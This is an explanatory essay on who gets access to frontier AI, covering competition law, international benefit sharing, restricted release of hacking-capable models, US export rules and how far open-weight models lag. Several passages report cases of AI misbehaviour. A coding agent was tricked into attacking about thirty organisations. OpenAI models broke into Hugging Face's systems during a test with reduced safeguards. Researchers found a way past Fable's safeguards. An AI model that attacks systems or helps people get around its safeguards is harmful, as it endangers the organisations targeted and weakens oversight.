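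Competition law can also force a company to share, but only under narrow conditions. In a 1983 case between the telephone companies MCI and AT&T, a US appeals court listed four: a monopolist controls an essential facility, a competitor can't reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist refuses access, and sharing is feasible. In a 2004 case involving Verizon, the Supreme Court said it had never recognised this doctrine and declined to recognise it then. The European Union's Court of Justice has gone further. Its 1998 *Bronner* judgment required the input to be indispensable, but in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the court relaxed that requirement for platforms that their owners had built for other companies to use.

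Frontier models would be difficult to fit into the stricter tests, because a developer could point to a rival's model, or to an open-weight one a few months behind, and ask why its own is essential. The developer would still have a strong commercial reason to refuse. In the earlier example, one firm with the model earns 100 and two earn 30 each, so an order to sell access for a fee of 30 would leave the developer with 60. Much of the lost 40 would reach consumers through lower prices. They would benefit as customers of the competing firms, but competition law would not give any household a subscription.

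The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, doesn't guarantee public access to advanced AI. Its preamble mentions "equal access", but in a list of explicitly non-binding ethical principles. Codes of conduct on inclusive design are voluntary. The binding parts are narrower. For instance, developers of systems classed as high-risk must make them accessible to people with disabilities, and small companies get priority in official testing programmes, but neither rule requires anyone to provide a frontier model to the public.

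### Countries without a frontier developer

A country can regulate a foreign developer only as long as the developer wants to do business there. Most countries would therefore have to get a guarantee of access from another state's companies, and that state might object.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis of GovAI, an AI policy institute, examine what richer countries and companies might share and describe three motives for sharing it. The first is to speed up development in poorer countries. The second is to help those countries build AI and influence its course, so that they don't depend on foreigners. The third is strategic, since leading states may want, for example, to win markets from a rival or persuade other countries to accept safety standards in return for access.

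These motives lead to different policies. Lower API prices in poor countries may satisfy someone who cares about clinics and schools, but could make things worse for someone who cares about independence, because they give the supplier more influence over the countries that depend on it. Clare and colleagues note that a leading state might regard that dependence as an advantage.

They discuss sharing access, the resources for building AI, or the money it earns. The three leave a recipient with very different things if the supplying government changes its mind:

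- **Access.** Subsidised subscriptions can stop within hours. The recipient could sue the developer, but the developer would reply that its own government had forbidden the sale.
- **Resources.** Time on a shared foreign computer can stop just as quickly. Chips already inside the recipient's borders would keep running, and so would trained staff, but US chip rules could prevent the country from replacing or expanding its machines.
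- **Money.** A country keeps what it has already received, and can spend it on schools instead of AI. Future payments can stop. If the payments come from shares in American companies, Washington could freeze those too.

Clare and colleagues also say that markets might make much of this unnecessary. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and API prices are falling. This weakens the case for subsidising ordinary chat more than the case for sharing resources, because downloading a model gives a country no influence over how the next one is built. The harder problem is that companies and leading states have little reason to give away what is most valuable to them.

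Leicht's proposal to trade cheap energy for access to frontier models gives developers a reason to keep providing that access, since a company that broke the deal would lose the power for its data centre. If Washington tried to block access, it would face an "angry lobby" of companies with money at stake abroad. Host countries would also need to secure the data centres, because developers won't put valuable model weights where a spy could copy them.

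The threat to cut the power is large, but a company that accepts it also takes a large risk. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre with its chips costs $40 billion and lasts five years, so that each idle year wastes $8 billion. A discount of $20 per megawatt-hour saves the company about $175 million a year. If the company sees a 5 percent chance each year that its government will make it break the contract and lose a year's use, its expected loss is $400 million a year. To break even, it would need a discount of about $46 per megawatt-hour, which in many places is most of the price of electricity. Leicht accepts that the incentive must match the risk and is optimistic that the two sides can agree.

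Even then, the country couldn't force delivery. An American company would rather lose power to a data center than break American law. The host could seize the chips and run open-weight models on them, but it couldn't run the model it had been promised, because the developer could erase the weights remotely. The contract makes a cut-off expensive for American companies, so its value depends on whether the US government cares about that expense. The contract also only reserves access, and the country's citizens or government still have to pay for the tokens.

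A country that trains its own model can keep using it whatever other countries or companies decide. South Korea can afford to try, but its 10,000 new chips come from an American company, and the largest American clusters have hundreds of thousands. A country of 5 million people that spent as much per person would get fewer than 1,000 chips. Several small countries could pool their money, as European states do for particle physics at CERN. They would then depend on one another, and would need to agree in advance on where to put the computers and who may copy the weights. If every member keeps a copy, no member can cut the others off from that model.

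Leicht doesn't think such middle powers can build frontier systems today, but he wants them to keep some ability to build in case other arrangements fail. That seems reasonable, because a national model a year or two behind the best could run a tax office during a dispute with Washington, even if few people chose to use it in ordinary times.

### Who uses AI when it is on offer

AI use varies far more between countries than the availability of free chatbots does. 김 cites estimates by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute that 70.1 percent of people in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, against 5.7 percent in Cambodia. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population, so they are probably less reliable where people mostly use phones. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft estimated that 24.7 percent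 of working-age people in richer countries used AI, compared with 14.1 percent in poorer ones, a gap that had grown by almost a percentage point in six months.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 compared countries' use of Claude per working-age person with their income per person. Where income was 1 percent higher, use was about 0.7 percent higher. On that pattern, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person. Claude is popular with programmers, who are more common in rich countries, so the difference may be smaller for other chatbots.

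There are also gaps within countries where access is easy. In South Korea, 49 percent of large companies use AI but only 29 percent of small and medium-sized ones do, according to figures 김 reports. The rate is 40 percent for companies in and around Seoul and 18 percent elsewhere. All these companies can buy the same subscriptions. The smaller ones may lack the money, or staff with time to work out what AI could do for them. A free account wouldn't solve the second problem.

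The evidence on women's and men's use of AI has changed quickly. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted users by whether their first names were typically masculine or feminine. Among the names they could classify, the feminine share rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. These figures count accounts on one free-to-use service and can't show whether women and men use it equally for paid work.

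In *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found that women used generative AI less than men in nearly every region, sector and occupation. The gap remained in new data they collected from a setting where people had been given a better chance to try the technology.

Encouragement may help more than access alone. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful. Of those whose employers encouraged them to use one, 83 percent did, compared with 47 percent of the others, and the differences between groups of workers were smaller. Some of this may be because firms with eager staff have more reason to encourage AI use. Malta's compulsory course encourages people to use AI but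 is also an obstacle. By November, about 18,000 applicants hadn't finished the course and so had no subscription.

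## The case that some capabilities should not be available to everyone

If a government paid for everyone to use the most capable model, people who break into hospital computers and demand a ransom would get it too. Most uses of AI don't raise this problem, but a model that can find serious flaws in software or help make a biological weapon can be used to harm people who have never used it. Supporters of restriction argue that equal access to these capabilities is dangerous, and that the people who defend against attacks should get the model first.

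### Why defenders need a head start

An attacker can use a software flaw the day they find it, but a defender has to write a fix, test it, send it out and wait for customers to install it. Suppose a new model lets anybody find a certain flaw within a day, and getting the fix onto most machines takes 60 days. If both sides get the model at the same time, attackers have about two months to exploit the flaw on most machines. If defenders get it 90 days earlier, most machines have the fix before attackers can use the model to look for the flaw.

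If fixing a flaw takes p days and defenders have a head start of h days, most machines stay exposed for p − h days, or not at all if h is at least p. With equal access, h is zero. A head start can't remove the danger completely, because an attacker needs only one working flaw, and a company that fixes 95 percent of 1,000 serious flaws still has 50.

Anthropic argued that some capabilities should not be available to everyone in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. By June, the organisations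 with early access had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the slow part was now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations in 2025. The agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The paper also cites tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company. A full attempt cost about £65, so a hundred attempts would cost about £6,500.

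However, the same evidence limits the argument. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. A hospital that is a year behind on updates is already vulnerable to people using models released last year, so withholding a new model does little to protect it.

Biology is a harder case because nobody can send out a fix overnight. The first vaccines against COVID-19 took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast, and then people had to make and inject billions of doses. If p is well over a year, a head start of three months achieves little. A model that could really help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen would therefore need restrictions for years, perhaps permanently. Testing how much a model helps someone make a pathogen is also much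 harder than testing whether it can find software flaws, since no responsible laboratory would run the complete test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives both biology and cybersecurity as reasons for selling that model only to vetted organisations.

### Who got Mythos, and when

Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview first. It named eleven partners, all headquartered in the United States. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services run much of the world's cloud computing, while Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Apple make chips, network equipment or devices. The others were two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Everyone else, including most governments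 and independent security researchers, had to wait.

Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage. After that, the model would cost them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the credits would cover up to 800 billion output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

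Access then widened in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations | Use Mythos Preview for defensive work |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | The same, after meeting security requirements |
| August 21 | Business customers on Claude's Enterprise plan | Scan their own code with Mythos 5, without using the model directly |
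| October 6 | Security professionals who pass a review | Use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards that depend on their tier |

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it looked for organisations whose software or services a great many people depend on. It estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, but Anthropic wouldn't publish their names or countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them. The Financial Times also listed 14 countries, which IDM reproduces. All but India were rich, and none was in Africa or Latin America.

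The August change let many more people benefit from a dangerous capability without giving them direct control of it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that most of the risk comes from letting a person steer the model. A customer who submits code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested fixes can't easily tell Mythos to attack somebody else. However, the customer also can't use the capability for a defensive task that the product's designers didn't foresee.

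By October, Anthropic had replaced its single level of vetted access for security work with three tiers, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which Anthropic has since extended to Mythos 5.2. That model costs about two-thirds less per token than Mythos Preview did in April.

OpenAI took a different approach and mainly restricted what its model would agree to do. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, but approved defenders got a version that refused fewer security requests. On May 7, OpenAI also began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to organisations that protect critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it had trained this version mostly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable. So a shop owner and a power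 company had nearly the same model for ordinary work, but only the power company could get full help testing its defences. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes the resulting product, Daybreak, as more open than Mythos but still carefully restricted.

OpenAI's Daybreak now has two tiers. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, while Red is for approved businesses, with occasional exceptions. The tier matters most for the newest models, because OpenAI currently reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only for Red customers and requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. A freelance researcher can therefore apply for Anthropic's best security model but normally can't get OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI also warns that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access.

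### The events of June 2026

The US government began to take part in these decisions on June 2, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The White House published an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. A classified threshold determines which models this covers.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, so only strong safeguards kept Fable's users from the abilities Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April.

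On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

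The letter cited national security without giving details. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. If officials believed that the method might expose everything Mythos could do, they had a serious reason to act quickly, because Fable was on sale around the world and an attacker needs only a short time to copy a working method of attack.

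Anthropic obeyed but disagreed, saying the method was narrow and revealed nothing that only Mythos could do. In its own tests, several weaker models gave equivalent results, including Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled a model for every flaw of this kind, no developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures.

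On June 26, a second Commerce letter let approved US institutions use Mythos 5 again and let Anthropic's foreign employees work with it. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for many Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The safeguard also interrupted harmless programming work more often, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary users. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with computing power to test them.

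The public knows the government's reason mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small. Even on the government's account, nationality was a poor way to sort safe users from dangerous ones. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a hospital in Germany. The law may explain this better than the motive does, since the Commerce Department acted under export controls, which regulate what foreigners may receive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who called the order the first use of such controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights.

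### GPT-5.6 and the rule on remote chips

OpenAI's next frontier model, GPT-5.6, also went to a limited group before the public could use it. For most users the wait was short, and even free ChatGPT now runs on a smaller version of the model. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers had accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. If officials approve customers one by one, they can stop a developer from selling to a foreign hospital that is ready to pay.

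In November the government turned to the chips used to train and run models. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

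The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies the operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 40 percent of their top speed, these chips would take more than ten years to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. They would fill 95 servers, enough for about 24,000 short conversations at once with a model like Kimi K2. The limit fits the rule's aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), of hindering companies from "countries of concern" in training advanced models. A Chinese company could still serve a modest number of foreign customers from such a data centre, but a popular service would soon pass the limit.

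The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks buyers there may pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor therefore has to apply for a licence, while an American competitor there can file monthly reports instead. American ownership may make smuggling less likely, but the exemption also favours American cloud companies and makes it harder for these countries to own the machines that would protect them from a cut-off.

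### Who chooses the defenders

AI developers decide who counts as a defender, and some applicants are their customers or rivals. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, had access from the start. A smaller competitor without it would have had to compete with them using a weaker model.

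Supporters can reply that many of the benefits reach people who never get access. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a dentist in Peru who installs the update is as safe from it as Microsoft is. A developer that can give access to only a few companies should therefore start with those whose software runs on the most machines, even if they are already rich. This argument justifies giving Microsoft access to repair Windows, but not letting a security company use the same access to build products that its rivals can't match.

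Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 organisations, so even if only 200,000 had applied, there would have been about one place for every thousand applicants. Someone had to choose among them, and proper vetting takes time.

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, researcher Louise Marie Hurel accepts that there are good reasons for tiers of access. But she objects to who sets them, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for those refused. Handing the choice to officials wouldn't solve this by itself, since the US executive order uses a classified threshold. She contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators published legal powers to examine models. When Anthropic launched Glasswing,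 it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work.

Foreign defenders have a more urgent complaint, because a government may run its tax office or hospitals on software that nobody uses elsewhere, and updates to common software such as Windows won't fix its flaws. If attackers get a strong model while the defenders' access depends on the US government, an allied country can be worse off than if nobody had the model. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned after the June order that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

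The American reply is that wider access would also give hostile states access, because a spy can pose as a hospital administrator and an ally's computers may be easier to break into. These risks are a good reason for security checks on each organisation, but a weaker reason for barring every foreigner, including the European bodies that Anthropic had just vetted.

Restrictions may also drive users to alternatives that are harder to control. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to block access to it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China paid tens of billions of dollars for their own systems. In AI, the substitute is often a Chinese model that anyone can download. Hurel expects restrictions to make such models more attractive, particularly in poorer countries.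 These models' safeguards are easier to remove, so restrictions meant to limit the spread of hacking tools could increase it.

But in mid-2026, the restricted models were still well ahead in hacking. In July, British and American government testers evaluated Moonshot's new open-weight model, Kimi K3. It took over a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a test with 41 recent flaws in web browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20. The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the results include abilities that restrictions were keeping from the public. Three months after Glasswing began, restricting access still gave defenders some advantage.

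That advantage was always temporary. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Giving defenders access first therefore makes sense as a way to use a short period, but it fails if the organisations with access find flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

Withholding a model from the public also doesn't restrict the developer's own use of it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, during an internal security test with reduced safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the way OpenAI ran and contained the test, and point out that rules on public release wouldn't have prevented the break-in. A government worried about hacking would have to supervise developers as well as their customers.

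### Telling safety from self-interest

Safety can also be a convenient excuse. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is advertising how powerful it is, and Axios notes that selective access lets developers keep hacking tools from criminals while making money from the tools. Safety arguments can just as easily be mixed with the pursuit of national advantage. Anthropic said in its announcement of Glasswing that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". In its notice about the chip rule, BIS (2026) lists "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" as part of its mission, alongside national security.

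A developer's own explanation can't show whether it withholds a model for safety or for competitive advantage, because a company protecting its profits would also say that it cared about safety. Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one motive than the other. Suppose safety and competition are at first equally likely to be the main motive. If 80 percent of safety-minded developers and 40 percent of competitive ones would publish their criteria for access, then seeing published criteria raises the chance of a safety motive from 50 to 67 percent. If 50 percent of safety-minded developers but only 5 percent of competitive ones would promise not to build products with the withheld model, that promise alone would raise the chance from 50 to 91 percent. A promise that costs a company money is better evidence, provided that outsiders can check whether the company keeps it.

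Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot. OpenAI lists what it considers for Daybreak, including identity, intended use and how much the applicant could help other defenders, but these factors are broad enough to justify almost any decision. The chip rule is more precise, with a numerical threshold, named countries and 60 days for public comment. Companies can see how to comply with it, but they can infer little about the motive from its precision, because a government could also write a precise rule to protect its own industry.

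Allowing appeals to someone outside the company would be stronger evidence, because a developer that wanted to exclude a rival would risk having to admit it. Neither the Glasswing announcement nor OpenAI's rules for Daybreak mention such appeals. In June, Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department, but its customers had no comparable way to challenge the order.

When a restriction has an expiry date, whoever imposed it has to justify extending it. Anthropic set no date for Mythos but said it would offer such models widely once it had good enough safeguards. It met much of that condition with Fable 5, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, which is hard to explain if it aimed to keep the model for itself. The June order ended after 18 days, but it had no published end date, so nobody outside the negotiations could have planned for that.

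The scope of a restriction is also evidence of a company's motive. Fable 5.2 performs almost as well as Mythos 5.2 on tests of scientific research, and its strongest limits apply to cybersecurity and biology. A company that mainly wanted a commercial advantage would have withheld the programming and research abilities that earn the most. Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research are an exception, because they restricted work that could help a rival developer.

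How a developer uses a model it withholds from others may be the best evidence of whether safety is the reason for withholding it. Anthropic can reasonably use Mythos to find flaws in its own systems. But when it put Mythos 5 into its scanning product, Claude Security, in August, other security companies' products were still "coming soon". A delay of a few weeks could reflect the work of connecting them safely. If a rival still couldn't get Mythos a year later for a scanner that met the same security standards and returned only flaws and fixes, safety would be a poor explanation.

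## How far behind the developers is the public?

The public is behind in two ways. First, developers have internal models that nobody else can use yet. Anthropic, for example, has each Mythos model before competing security companies do. Second, the closed models that developers sell are ahead of open-weight ones, so Anthropic's customers have Fable before anyone can download something as good. Outside testers have measured the lag of open-weight models many times. They know much less about internal models, and most of what they know comes from dates and charts that the developers choose to publish.

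### From internal use to public release

A developer usually has a model for months before selling it, and spends part of that time testing and refining it. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, AI Frontiers pointed out that OpenAI also had a model that could win a gold medal at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that the public would not get it for months.

The table gives dates for several models. The second column gives the latest date by which the developer must have had the model, so the true lags are longer than those in the last column. A dash marks a stage without a known date.

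| Model | Developer had it by | Approved users | General release | Lag of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | December 20, 2024 | – | April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Never, but Fable 5 followed on June 9 | 63 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | Due within days | A few days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Before November 9, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | November 9, 2026 (Fable only) | – |
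| Anthropic internal model | August 2026 | – | Not by December 5 | 96 days |
| Anthropic internal model | September 2026 | – | Not by December 5 | 66 days |
| OpenAI internal model | November 22, 2026 | – | Not by December 5 | 13 days |
| Anthropic internal model | November 2026 | – | Not by December 5 | 5 days |

The dates for o3 come from Epoch AI, which lists when OpenAI first presented the model and when it went on sale. The internal models appear in charts that the two companies published in late 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) showed Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and remarked that labs rarely share such data. An article in a Chinese technology publication, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), identified three unreleased models at the end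 of Anthropic's charts. The one from November scored well above Fable 5.2 on general capability, although Fable 5.2 had been on sale for less than a month.

A point on a chart doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff were using the model for their work. The date could mark the end of pretraining, and the August model may have been an experiment that nobody planned to sell. The November model's score makes it better evidence of a gap.

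The public also learns about internal models from their results. In October, according to Anthropic's paper, an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, without human input. The result refuted a conjecture about how hard such problems are. On December 4, papers from an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Mathematicians everywhere can now read and use both results, even though they can't use the OpenAI model.

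Developers also keep some research results private. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They had told the US government promptly, but they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Other companies could start hurrying only after the government's public warning on December 2. Defenders are meant to get this head start, but it also means that the developers and the government knew about a risk to everybody's data before everybody else did.

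### The model access gap

In mid-2026, safety researchers outside the labs began to worry about what they call the model access gap, the difference between the models a developer's staff can use and those available to independent researchers, auditors and others trying to make AI safer. They saw five possible causes. Their biggest worry was that a developer might not release its best model at all. It might also release the model late, add safeguards that block legitimate research, charge more than outsiders can pay, or keep to itself the tools for adapting the model.

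The AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI will speed up its own development, illustrates the effect of delay. In its forecast for June 2028, the newest AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast, while AI three months older makes it about twice as fast. By May 2029, those speedups are 1,700 times and 84 times, so a three-month delay that hardly matters now could become a twentyfold disadvantage. The forecast is speculative, and it probably overstates what outsiders would lose, since much of their work isn't software research.

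Some thought the models of mid-2026 might be the last generation that developers would release widely. Others doubted it because the companies depend on sales, and the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 have so far proved the doubters right. Some people did not want the gap closed for the public, because they thought shutting the public out could make an eventual pause in AI development easier, so long as safety groups kept their access.

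Access among those groups was uneven. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 without safeguards before release. Apollo Research, another testing group, did not have a version of Fable 5 without the restrictions on AI research. Even full access for a test may not help outsiders with their own work. An auditor studying a model needs to look inside it or retrain it, while a researcher who wants the model's help needs to use it for months, with plenty of tokens and few refusals.

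### How far behind open-weight models are

Testers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by counting the days between its release and that of the first closed model that scored as high. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with an index that combines many benchmarks. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By December 3, 2026, the lag had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

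The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Congress adopted the House chairmen's proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, a contractor that wanted to run its own model would be almost six months behind instead of three.

Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed models for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and got an average of four months. Its scores have margins of error, so it counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the average rose to six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier average of three months, for January 2023 to October 2025.

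Government testers tend to find longer lags. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April on nine benchmarks, two of which DeepSeek could not have trained on. CAISI (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it appeared to match models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

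In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking exercises and nearly seven on simulated attacks that need many steps in sequence. AISI had fewer of the long simulations, so it treats that result as weaker evidence.

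Later tests of hacking support the same conclusion. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights almost five months after Anthropic first gave approved customers access to Mythos 5.

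| Tester and date | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, some private | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Mathematics, science, software and hacking | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
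| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Many benchmarks | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | 5 months |

All of these estimates fall between three and eight months. The shorter ones mostly come from public benchmarks, which makes them slightly less reliable. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

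### Had Chinese models caught up by July 2026?

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. American officials and AI companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking by users' votes, and cost 40 percent less.

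Kimi K3 also did well in Moonshot's own results. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and counting wins gives narrow and wide margins the same weight.

In British and American government tests, Kimi K3 rarely took over a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 was still a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, which had reached step 11 a month after its release.

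So "nearly caught up" fairly described Kimi K3's performance on general public tests, where Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release, but not its ability to hack. The general gap had shrunk to 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Five days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scores 368 on Raschka's index, compared with Kimi's 337.

Extrapolating trends in this gap is risky. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to the lag on one benchmark and found that it would reach zero around December 3, 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Doubleword had warned that one benchmark didn't give the whole picture and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks.

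### Why months and scores can disagree

A benchmark can hide the gap between two models if both get nearly everything right. In CAISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, and Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On a private CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

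Benchmarks also go out of date when developers change what they are working on. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 on a combined measure. OpenAI had been making its existing kind of model cheaper and faster while it worked on a new kind that reasons at length before answering. The leading developers were moving on to abilities that the old tests barely measured. High scores also don't guarantee that people will find a model useful. Interconnects cites Google's Gemini 3, which had excellent scores but hardly featured in the agent tools people were using.

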